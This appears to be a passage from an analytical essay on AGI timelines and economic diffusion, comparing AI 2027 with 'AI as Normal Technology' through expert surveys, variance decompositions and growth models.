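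Under this definition, strong AGI would also remove some barriers to adoption, but not all of them. In a hospital, it would make no more mistakes than the best doctors, pick up unwritten procedures and coordinate with other AI systems, so unreliability and missing local knowledge would no longer be obstacles. But an insurer could still refuse to cover its diagnoses, a regulator could demand years of trials, and patients could ask for a human doctor. If Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of strong AGI would be abnormal even with these remaining barriers in place, they have given up a large part of their original argument.

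It is unclear whether AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on how soon the economy would change once strong AGI exists. Their agreement covers strong AGI that has been developed and deployed. If "deployed" means that a company offers it as a product, insurers and regulators may still keep it out of hospitals for decades. If it means that people across the economy already use it, most of the diffusion has already happened, and few would dispute that the economy would look very different. The five writers do not discuss a case in which strong AGI arrives in 2032 but stays out of most workplaces until 2060.

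Narayanan and Kapoor's other writing suggests that they conceded fairly little by agreeing that strong AGI within a decade would overturn their framework. They can still hold that an announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act, because they don't believe a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. In the joint statement, they describe AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. On this view, AI becomes strong AGI only after developers have improved it through a great deal of real use, so much of the slow work of adoption would come before strong AGI.

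*AI 2027* predicts that a company will build strong AGI and that the rest of the world will feel the effects soon afterwards. On this view, agreeing that the effects would be abnormal means agreeing that the diffusion lag would be short. The two sides can therefore accept the same sentence while disagreeing about how long the economy would take to respond once strong AGI exists.

Part of the apparent disagreement about capability is also a matter of definition. If people outperform AI at medical research in 2060 because the law forbids AI to run trials, Narayanan and Kapoor could count that as a limit on what AI can do. *AI 2027* would more naturally call it a barrier to using a capable system. The 40-year gap between their dates for strong AGI may therefore include some diffusion lag, but diffusion lag probably doesn't account for most of it, because Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that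 AI will learn and work reliably enough without long experience of the real world.

The agreement about the years before strong AGI is more substantive, because it doesn't follow from the definition of strong AGI. Both sides predict that industries will adopt weaker AI gradually and that people who lose a task will find another. Either prediction could be wrong, and Alexander had recently argued against the first. Given the two sides' reputations, this is also where one would least expect them to agree.

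A sharper test would be to ask both sides about a specific case. Suppose that in 2030 a company has a system that can learn any office job in a week, but no one outside the company has used it. How much faster would the economy be growing five years later? *AI 2027* describes an industrial explosion about a year after AI reaches roughly this level. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that no company could know its system had this ability before trying it in real offices. Until both sides give figures for such a case, it is hard to tell how much they still disagree about the diffusion lag itself.

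### Whether a middle ground exists

Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was "surprisingly hard" to find. They argued that each view is a coherent account of how technology changes society, so mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also suggested that their own view might already be the moderate one, because they think they expect larger effects on work than many economists do.

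In the same passage, they announced that they were working on the joint statement, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. Because two incompatible theories can make the same predictions for 2028, events before then may do little to show which one is right. In the joint statement, the five said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

Still, the guide makes a middle position seem harder to hold than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor write there that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set and doubt the other. Someone who expects slow adoption but considers misaligned AI a serious danger is between the two camps. Newman expects AGI soon and its main effects much later, while Erdil expects AGI late and rapid growth within a few years of it. Neither combination is obviously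 inconsistent. Newman's would be if AI could become generally capable only through widespread use, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, because slow adoption would then delay AGI too.

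## What surveys find when they ask the two questions separately

The joint statement gives the views of only the five people who wrote it. Researchers can survey hundreds of people, asking similar questions about what AI will be able to do and, separately, how the economy would then change.

Earlier surveys mostly asked only about capability, and even that was hard to ask clearly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts put the chance at 50% by 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations.

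Nobody knows what explains the gap. The word "occupation" may make people think of real jobs, with employers and customers, and so forecast adoption even though they were told to ignore it.

### A survey with three scenarios

Economist Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and their colleagues asked about both AI capability and its effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from the AI industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took participants about eight hours on average.

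Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days.

In the rapid scenario, AI systems can compete with and surpass "the best human minds and workers". "No human freelance software engineer can outperform AI", and the same is true of customer service agents, paralegals and bookkeepers. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. One AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract, while others run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can work in any home in the world and do the most demanding factory jobs. The scenario is close to strong AGI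 but also includes skilled robots.

An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as human professionals and costs no more than their salary. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption", and regulation, social norms and slow integration could all keep AI from doing tasks it is capable of.

Respondents then forecast the economy based on their own overall expectations and again assuming each scenario. The growth figures below are medians, in percent a year.

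| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the rapid scenario | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Growth 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

### Much better AI, slightly faster growth

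Economists expect a lot of progress in AI. They give the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent, almost the same as the AI experts' 62 percent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. Yet they forecast overall growth of 2.5 percent, barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years.

The forecast of 2.5 percent growth implies a small but real acceleration compared with other forecasts. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth up to 2029 at around 2 percent. Two official projections for the late 2040s put it at 1.3 and 1.6 percent, partly because the population is aging.

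The reason economists gave most often for expecting so little was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, lower immigration, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers.

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. The economy would then be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. The typical economist sees an 80 percent chance that growth falls between 1 and 7 percent. The median AI expert expects 5.3 percent, and about a quarter of AI experts expect 10 percent or more. No group's median comes near the 30 percent growth that some writers associate with AI this capable.

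A long diffusion lag is not enough to explain the economists' figures. If the gains were merely delayed, growth should be much faster 15 or 20 years after AI reached this level, but the forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario also has generative AI assisting with 62 percent of work hours in 2050, up from an estimated 3 percent or so in 2024. Some of that assistance could be trivial, such as rewording an email. Even so, many of these economists seem to believe that AI will spread widely and still add only about one percentage point to growth. That view is closer to the argument about bottlenecks than to the one about slow institutions.

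Their employment forecasts are also restrained. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to aging. The economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent and expect white-collar industries to employ about a fifth of the labor force, as they do today. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI does the work of every paralegal and bookkeeper at least as well and as cheaply as they do. The economists may expect law and custom to protect such jobs for 20 years, or expect new white-collar work to replace them. Some may not have taken the scenario literally.

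Groups with similar forecasts can still want very different policies. Only 13.7 percent of the economists would guarantee a government job to anyone who wants one, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. The most popular policy among the economists, supported by 71.8 percent, was retraining workers who lose jobs to automation.

### Dividing the spread of forecasts into four parts

Because the survey asks the two questions separately, Karger and colleagues could estimate whether forecasters disagree more about capability or about effects. They measured disagreement by the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean), which is useful here because it can be split into parts that add up to the total.

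For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, the calculation goes like this:

1. Each economist gave a low, a middle and a high growth figure, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three.
2. They had not asked for low and high figures in the slow and moderate scenarios. They therefore treated those two as one scenario and worked out what each economist must believe about it, given the economist's other answers.
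3. They pooled all the curves. Drawing a growth figure from this pool means picking a scenario, then an economist, then a value from that economist's curve for that scenario.
4. They calculated how much each of these choices adds to the variance.

The results were:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Different expectations among economists for growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
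| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Different probabilities among economists for the scenarios | 0.3% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from each economist's own great uncertainty, rather than from disagreement between economists. Differences over growth at a given level of capability account for about 50 times as much of the disagreement as differences over capability. Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

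An example shows why the share for capability is so small. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Suppose one economist says 7 percent, another says 20 percent, and both think the rapid scenario would add 1.3 percentage points to growth, which is the difference between the economists' median forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios (3.3 and 2.0 percent). The second economist considers rapid progress almost three times as likely, but their expected growth rates differ by only 0.17 points (0.13 × 1.3). If both thought the rapid scenario would add 20 points, their expected growth rates would differ by 2.6 points.

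The part of the variance that comes from disagreement about capability is

variance of the probabilities × (growth in the rapid scenario − growth in the other two)²

The published shares imply that the economists' probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points and that the growth gap is about one point. Multiplying 0.08² by 1² gives 0.0064, which is 0.3 percent of the total variance of about 2.23. Because the formula squares the growth gap, disagreement about capability explains little of the variance when forecasters expect capability to have little effect on growth. Even if half of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it would not happen, their disagreement would have explained less than a tenth of the variance.

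An invented example in the paper's appendix gives the opposite result. One forecaster sees a 40 percent chance of rapid progress and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while the other sees a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect growth of 2 to 2.4 percent otherwise. Disagreement about capability accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3 percent. So capability can be the main dispute under this method, but only when the forecasters expect capable AI to transform the economy.

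About 10.5 points of the 16.1 percent come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may disagree about immigration, trade or recessions as much as about AI. Disagreement about growth in the rapid scenario accounts for the other 5.6 points, which is still much more than 0.3 but a smaller part of the total than the paper's conclusion suggests.

The other groups show the same pattern. The table shows what share of the variance in growth forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement.

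| | Effects, 2030 | Capability, 2030 | Effects, 2050 | Capability, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16.1% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 14.3% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.4% |
| Economists and AI experts together | 15.5% | 0.4% | 26.3% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10.8% | 0.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| Public | 17.5% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 0.3% |

AI experts disagree among themselves about AI's long-run effects more than economists do. Their forecasts of how many people will work in 2050 differ even more, and disagreement about effects accounts for 62 percent of the variance in those forecasts.

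### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

A few months earlier, Tom Cunningham had concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought economists and people in the AI industry differed mainly about how fast capabilities will improve, and much less about how fast AI will spread or how well it can substitute for people.

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (a model from Epoch AI). Twelve are below 3 points. The exceptions are Epoch AI's model and one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, at 18 points. In both, AI automates all work within a few decades. AI Frontiers also begins its explanation of the gap between forecasts with which jobs AI can automate.

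The models with low estimates are less clear evidence, because they mix assumptions about AI with assumptions about its use. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Automating them saves 27 percent of their labor costs, and labor makes up somewhat more than half of all costs, so he estimates a gain of about 0.7 percent. If AI could affect every task and nothing else changed, the gain would be five times as large, but still only about 3.5 percent in ten years. For the model to produce explosive growth, firms would also have to automate a larger share of those tasks and save more by doing so. Both depend partly on how good and cheap AI is and partly on how firms respond.

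Epoch AI's figure is also not quite a forecast. Ege Erdil, who was lead author on the paper about the model, said he did not personally expect growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues have direct evidence against part of Cunningham's explanation. Economists who were told to assume extremely capable AI still predicted growth of only 3.5 percent, so doubts about AI progress can't be the only reason they expect modest growth. Cunningham could answer that this rapid scenario falls short of AGI as he defines it. But the scenario includes capable robots and AI chief executives, so the difference is too small to explain the gap between 3.5 percent and the growth of more than 50 percent a year in his own calculation.

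The two conclusions can still both be right, because they are about different people. Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, while the survey's main result describes disagreement among economists. Capability accounts for only 0.4 percent of the disagreement even when the survey's AI experts are included, but those experts gave the rapid scenario a probability of 16.1 percent, hardly more than the economists did and much less than Amodei's forecast implies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with views as strong as his.

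The two disagreements between an economist and someone like Amodei also compound. If an insider gives the rapid scenario an 80 percent chance and expects it to add 20 points to growth, the insider's expected gain is 16 points. An economist who gives it a 14 percent chance and expects 1.3 points has an expected gain of about 0.2 points. Adopting the insider's probability would raise the economist's expected gain to only about 1 point, and adopting the insider's view of the effects instead would raise it to 2.8 points. Most of the gap closes only if the economist adopts both.

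### Where the survey still mixes the two questions

The scenarios combine several kinds of progress. Two people who both imagine the rapid scenario may have different AI systems in mind, for example because one of them doubts that robotics will advance as described. If they then forecast different growth rates, the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small because, they say, people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

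Treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one also hides some disagreement about capability. Economists disagreed more about the probability of the slow scenario than about that of the rapid one. A quarter of them put the slow scenario at 17 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 60 percent or more. Median growth is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by about 0.26 points. That is more than the 0.17 points in the earlier example, yet the calculation counts it as disagreement about effects. By a rough estimate, this accounts for one or two of the 16.1 percentage points. Correcting it would make disagreement about capability several times more important, but still much less important than disagreement about effects.

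A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the "2030" growth forecasts cover the five years up to the beginning of 2030. An economist who expected an enormous boom to start in 2031 could still have answered 3.3 percent. The 2030 results therefore provide little evidence about what happens after AI becomes this capable.

The 2050 forecasts leave plenty of time for economic effects, but by then the scenarios no longer distinguish levels of capability very well. One economist wrote that AI would reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case. A superforecaster thought AGI would probably exist by then whichever scenario came true. People who disagree about AI progress in the 2030s and 2040s therefore appear to disagree about its economic effects. To measure the diffusion lag directly, a survey would have to ask about growth a fixed number of years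 after AI reaches a given level, whenever that happens.

Other choices probably pulled the forecasts toward ordinary growth. The survey displayed historical data next to each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have anchored people's answers. When they pooled the forecasts, they counted any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent to keep a few extreme answers from dominating. Many AI experts consider such growth possible, so the cap hides some of their disagreement about effects. It also narrows the gap between the scenarios, which makes disagreement about capability look less important.

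They also left out answers that were mathematically inconsistent, which removed 7 percent of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 22 percent of the AI experts'. An answer can be inconsistent if it gives rapid progress a high probability but overall growth a narrow range. Leaving these answers out may therefore have removed some of the people who thought rapid progress most likely.

The sample is small and not very representative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had hoped to include. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of experienced and American economists. Without this adjustment, the economists' growth forecast for the late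 2040s in the rapid scenario would be 4.0 percent rather than 3.5.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that surveys computer scientists, economists, and AI industry and policy experts every month. Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced it. In February 2026, 231 of LEAP's experts answered a shorter version of the same survey. They considered rapid progress more likely, but their growth forecasts were similar.

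| | Karger and colleagues' economists | LEAP economists | LEAP computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the rapid scenario | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Growth 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The LEAP economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, yet their overall forecast up to 2030 was the same. This follows from the earlier arithmetic, since an extra 10 percentage points of probability for a scenario that adds about one point of growth adds only 0.1 points to the forecast. Computer scientists gave the rapid scenario a lower probability than the LEAP economists did but expected it to have a larger effect. This does not fit the idea that economists forecast slow growth because they underestimate the technology.

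Karger and colleagues ran most of their survey earlier, and they suggest that the later probabilities may be higher because people had started to expect faster progress. But in June 2025, before either survey began, a similar panel of 361 experts had already given the rapid scenario an average probability of 22.3 percent. The difference may therefore be due more to who answered than to when they answered.

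Both surveys closed by early March 2026, so neither reflects the improvement in coding agents that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their timelines that spring. The superforecasters' low probabilities deserve particular caution, since the writer Benjamin Todd found in October 2026 that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most.

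## Whether each question depends on the answer to the other

Karger and colleagues could separate capability from growth because they told people to assume a given level of AI. In reality the two may affect each other. If AI can become generally capable only by doing real jobs, slow adoption will delay capability too. And if very capable AI spreads faster than weaker AI, estimating the diffusion lag requires knowing how capable the AI will be. In either case, a forecaster can't predict when the economy will change by picking a date for AGI and adding a standard number of years.

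### Whether AI needs real use to become generally capable

In the joint statement that Asterisk published, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building strong AGI, which they see as a property of a system and its environment together, will require real-world feedback, and that this will limit the pace of progress. Newman concludes in *Lab vs. Life* that each advance therefore has to wait until people have widely used the previous one, so each round of improvement will take years if adoption does.

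Newman illustrates this with Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AlphaZero, which could practice chess against itself, and self-driving cars. When he wrote in 2025, Waymo's cars had been in development for 20 years and still did not carry passengers on freeways or in snow. Trials on real streets also reveal problems that few engineers would think to simulate. For example, idle Waymo cars that gathered in a parking lot began honking at one another in the middle of the night.

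In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander blames the slow progress of self-driving cars on how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. Alexander sees no reason future AI could not learn from as few examples as people do, or fewer. He adds that an efficient enough learner might work out a great deal about people and society from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

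This is a good answer to the claim that feedback must take decades, but it doesn't remove the need for feedback. The teenager still practices in a real car on real roads. A conversation with ChatGPT also rarely records whether the advice worked.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the necessary data does not exist, so learning more from each example would not help. Programming is an exception because the internet is full of code, which is what programmers produce. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed's example is Anthropic's model Claude, which writes persuasively about strategy for the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

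Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap. AI researchers in an isolated data center could judge a new model only by testing it, and tests miss a lot. According to Reed, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone tries to sell it. He therefore expects an isolated AI that improves itself to get better at tests but not much better at other things. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed still thinks that superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

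Amodei disagrees that each skill needs its own practice. In his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he pointed out that early language models trained on a narrow range of text did badly on other kinds, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to generalize. He expects reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, to generalize in the same way as companies extend it from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said that models already transfer skills from work a program can check to work it can't. What little doubt he has about long-run capability concerns work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars.

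Reed has seen no convincing evidence of such broad transfer. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI companies, says that one engineer spends a week building each one to fix one observed failure. If models generalized well from this training, Reed would expect companies to have shown it by now. This is essentially Patel's argument about AI companies' spending, and it has the same weakness, because spending on environments is consistent with both views. Amodei would not speak for other companies, but he said that Anthropic builds its environments so that its models will generalize, not to teach them every skill.

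### Research inside a company

The scenario *AI 2027* depends mainly on AI research, where feedback is much easier to get. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) notes that researchers in computational fields can often get it directly, by running code, simulating a system or checking a proof. Biologists must confirm hypotheses in a laboratory, and medical researchers must also satisfy clinical and regulatory requirements. The paper therefore suggests computational fields may become more fully automated first. AI researchers may also need fewer real experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to do AI research with feedback from a second model, which predicts how experiments will turn out.

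Feedback is one obstacle, but AI agents also seem to lack some research skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026), a pair of case studies from July, agents fixed their own code, managed processors and ran large experiments without help, but did not produce papers good enough for a top conference. They were poor at judging which criticisms to act on, struggled to find a new approach when a hypothesis failed and could not effectively back out of approaches that weren't working. It is hard to see how wider use of AI in banks or hospitals would supply these skills, though newer agents may already do better.

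The AI Futures Project is probably right that AI research could speed up a lot before the rest of the economy changes. But an AI that is excellent at AI research can't necessarily run a hospital. For *AI 2027* to be right, the automated researchers also have to build AI that quickly learns unfamiliar jobs. Newman mentions that this could happen if a superhuman programmer has general skills, such as planning, that are useful everywhere. Reed doubts that researchers could perfect a general learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

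### How much real use would be enough

Even if AI has to learn from real work, it may not need much of it. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Dwarkesh Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to each learn a lot and the next thousand to learn less. The millionth may learn nothing important that the others missed. Waymo learned to drive with its own fleet, a tiny part of the traffic on American roads. An AI company could do something similar in other industries. Reed suggests that the best strategy for Anthropic or OpenAI may be to take over whole lines of business and run them, rather than wait for existing firms to adopt their models.

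Capability would then depend on some deployment in each field but not on economy-wide impact, and it could still come years before that impact. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that AI systems' experience may be hard to pool. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that organizations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and that the law may forbid it in fields such as health care. The AI systems in a thousand hospitals might then each have to learn separately.

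Patel also describes a future in which wide use makes AI so capable, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website. AI systems take jobs throughout the economy and learn while they work, even if no AI is rapidly designing its own successors. In this case capability depends on diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but the lag between the two dates is short because AI becomes generally capable while people are already using it everywhere. So the need for real-world feedback implies a later date for AGI, and how much later depends on how fast people adopt AI that is still learning, but it does not by itself imply a long lag.

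### Adoption pays for computing power

Capability also depends on adoption because better models require more computing power, which AI companies increasingly buy with revenue from customers. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that computing power costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from it. The company can spend the difference on training. A year earlier, AI companies were covering their losses with venture capital.

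This kind of adoption can be narrow. Dylan Patel named the trading firm Jane Street as one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and he repeated a rumor that Meta had at one point provided as much as a tenth of Anthropic's business. A few such customers can pay for a lot of training while most of the economy hardly changes. Investors also pay before the revenue arrives. Patel expected the leading AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, and capital spending on AI to be about $2 trillion that year. How fast AI capabilities improve therefore depends partly on how much adoption investors expect.

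The two Patels discussed a trend in which each leading company triples its computing power every year, from about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 54 at the end of 2028. On that trend, a company that could afford only half of what it had planned would fall less than eight months behind. A lasting slowdown would delay it more. If its computing power doubled every year instead of tripling, it would take more than three years, rather than two, to reach 54 gigawatts.

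Amodei has warned that a wrong forecast could ruin a single company. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* adds that fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold would bankrupt a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing power. Starting from $10 billion in 2025, annual revenue would reach $1 trillion after two years of tenfold growth but only $250 billion after two years of fivefold growth. AI companies that know this will order less computing power than their own capability forecasts would justify, so doubts about diffusion slow capability even before anyone knows whether those doubts are correct.

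The need for revenue also makes it difficult to keep advanced AI secret for long. Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not releasing their best models. When a company does this, competitors' products catch up with the ones it sells, its revenue per megawatt stalls and it can no longer outbid others for computing power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts to withhold its best model in January 2027. Existing contracts could probably supply it with computing power for some months, but it would have trouble financing several more years of rapid growth without selling what it had built. A government, or investors who knew what the company had, could fund that growth instead.

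### How faster progress in AI could shorten the lag

The dependence may also run the other way, with more capable AI shortening the lag. Cunningham argues this with a calculation. Potential output is what the economy could produce if people fully used existing technology. He supposes that AGI doubles it every year by adding AI workers, and that actual output closes half of any gap in 20 years. This rate comes from historical research on how technologies spread, and Cunningham considers it very conservative.

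If Y is actual output and P is potential output, the assumption is

dY/dt = k × (P − Y), where k = ln(2)/20 = 0.0347 a year

In other words, output rises each year by about 3.5 percent of the gap. Now suppose that potential output grows at a continuous rate g. Actual output eventually grows at the same rate and settles at a fixed fraction of potential, k/(k + g). The lag is the time since potential output was as low as actual output is now:

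lag = ln(1 + g/k)/g

If potential grows by 5 percent a year, actual output settles at 41 percent of potential and lags it by about 18 years. If potential doubles every year, g is 0.693 and the lag is 4.4 years. The first years of doubling look like this, with actual and potential output both starting at 1.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.5% |
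| 2 | 4 | 1.08 | 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.24 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 97% |

Cunningham concludes that even with such slow diffusion, the economy would more than double in five years and then roughly double every year. But growth in the first year would be only 1.5 percent, so AGI could exist for a year or two before the national accounts showed anything unusual.

The lag shortens in this calculation because potential output grows so fast that a small part of it soon exceeds the whole old economy. People do not get any better at adopting technology, since k stays the same. The economy uses 41 percent of its potential when potential grows by 5 percent a year, but less than 5 percent when potential doubles every year. Growth could therefore be explosive even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people would leave most of AI's abilities unused for decades.

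### If institutions change at their own pace

The calculation assumes that adoption speeds up in proportion to the gap. By year 5, potential output exceeds actual output by about 30 times the size of the original economy, so closing 3.5 percent of the gap in a year adds more than the whole original economy. A skeptic can reply that people would have to build, approve and learn to use all of this, and that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the speed of that process "inherently limited". If a hospital needs ten years to change how it works, it may need ten years whether the change doubles its output or multiplies it by 30.

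The result changes a lot under other assumptions that are about as plausible. One is that actual output closes 3.5 percent of the gap each year, where the gap is the number of times actual output would have to double to reach potential output. Another is that every new ability takes 20 years to spread, however valuable it is. A third is that institutions can cope with growth of at most 5 percent a year. The table shows actual output under each assumption when potential output doubles every year.

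| How adoption works | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 3.5% of the gap in output each year (Cunningham) | 2.3 | 49 | 4.4 years |
| Closes 3.5% of the gap in doublings each year | 1.3 | 2.9 | 29 years |
| Every ability takes 20 years to spread | 1 | 1 | 20 years |
| Growth of at most 5% a year | 1.3 | 1.6 | keeps increasing |

A half-life of 20 years can therefore mean a lag of 4 years or 29, depending on the assumption. We can't easily tell from historical data which assumption is right, because they give much more similar results when potential output grows slowly, as it always has. At 2 percent growth, the lag is 23 years in Cunningham's version and 29 in the version that counts doublings. But growth can be fast even when the lag is long. After ten years in the version that counts doublings, the economy is already growing by more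 than 20 percent a year.

Slow adoption could also hold back potential output, which Cunningham takes as given, because the number of chips has to double every year and someone has to pay for them. Dylan Patel put capital spending on AI in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion, or around 1 percent of world output. If chips deliver 27 percent more computation per dollar each year, the rate Newman used, annual spending would be about 94 times larger after ten years. That would be an easily affordable 2 percent or so of world output if output had grown 49-fold, but about a third if it had grown only 2.9-fold. Long before spending reached that share, investors would probably stop paying for AI workers that few firms were using. More efficient algorithms could reduce the bill, but fast growth in potential output seems hard to sustain unless actual output also grows fast.

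The historical cases in the debate support both sides. American factories adopted electric power fastest once it had become much cheaper and labor more expensive, which suggests that adoption speeds up when there is more to gain. Air traffic control has hardly modernized, even though the benefits of doing so would be enormous. This is probably because a factory owner could decide to rebuild and would keep the profit, while nobody in air traffic control is in that position. Newman expects defenders of short timelines to argue that aggressive newcomers would force faster adoption, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. That could work for taxis and software, but not for courts, because a newcomer can't open a rival one.

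### Whether adoption has become faster

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they start to use a technology, but falling further behind in how much they use it. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion. The economic effects of a technology do not necessarily arrive sooner when people start using it sooner.

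Data on companies' use of AI is more recent but covers a very short period. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations. The amount of text it produced for customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had it in June 2025, the amount rose about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth. The increase at these firms shows how much diffusion can remain after deployment.

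A fourfold increase in nine months is very fast, but it measures text rather than useful work, and models may simply be writing longer answers. The study comes from OpenAI staff and paid contractors, and it covers only OpenAI's customers. The American public companies among them tend to be larger and to spend more on research than other public companies. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. The models also improved during those nine months, so the totals can't show whether firms used ChatGPT more because it had become better or because they had had time to get used to it. The first explanation would support the idea that capability speeds up adoption. Under the second, use might have grown just as much with a model that never changed.

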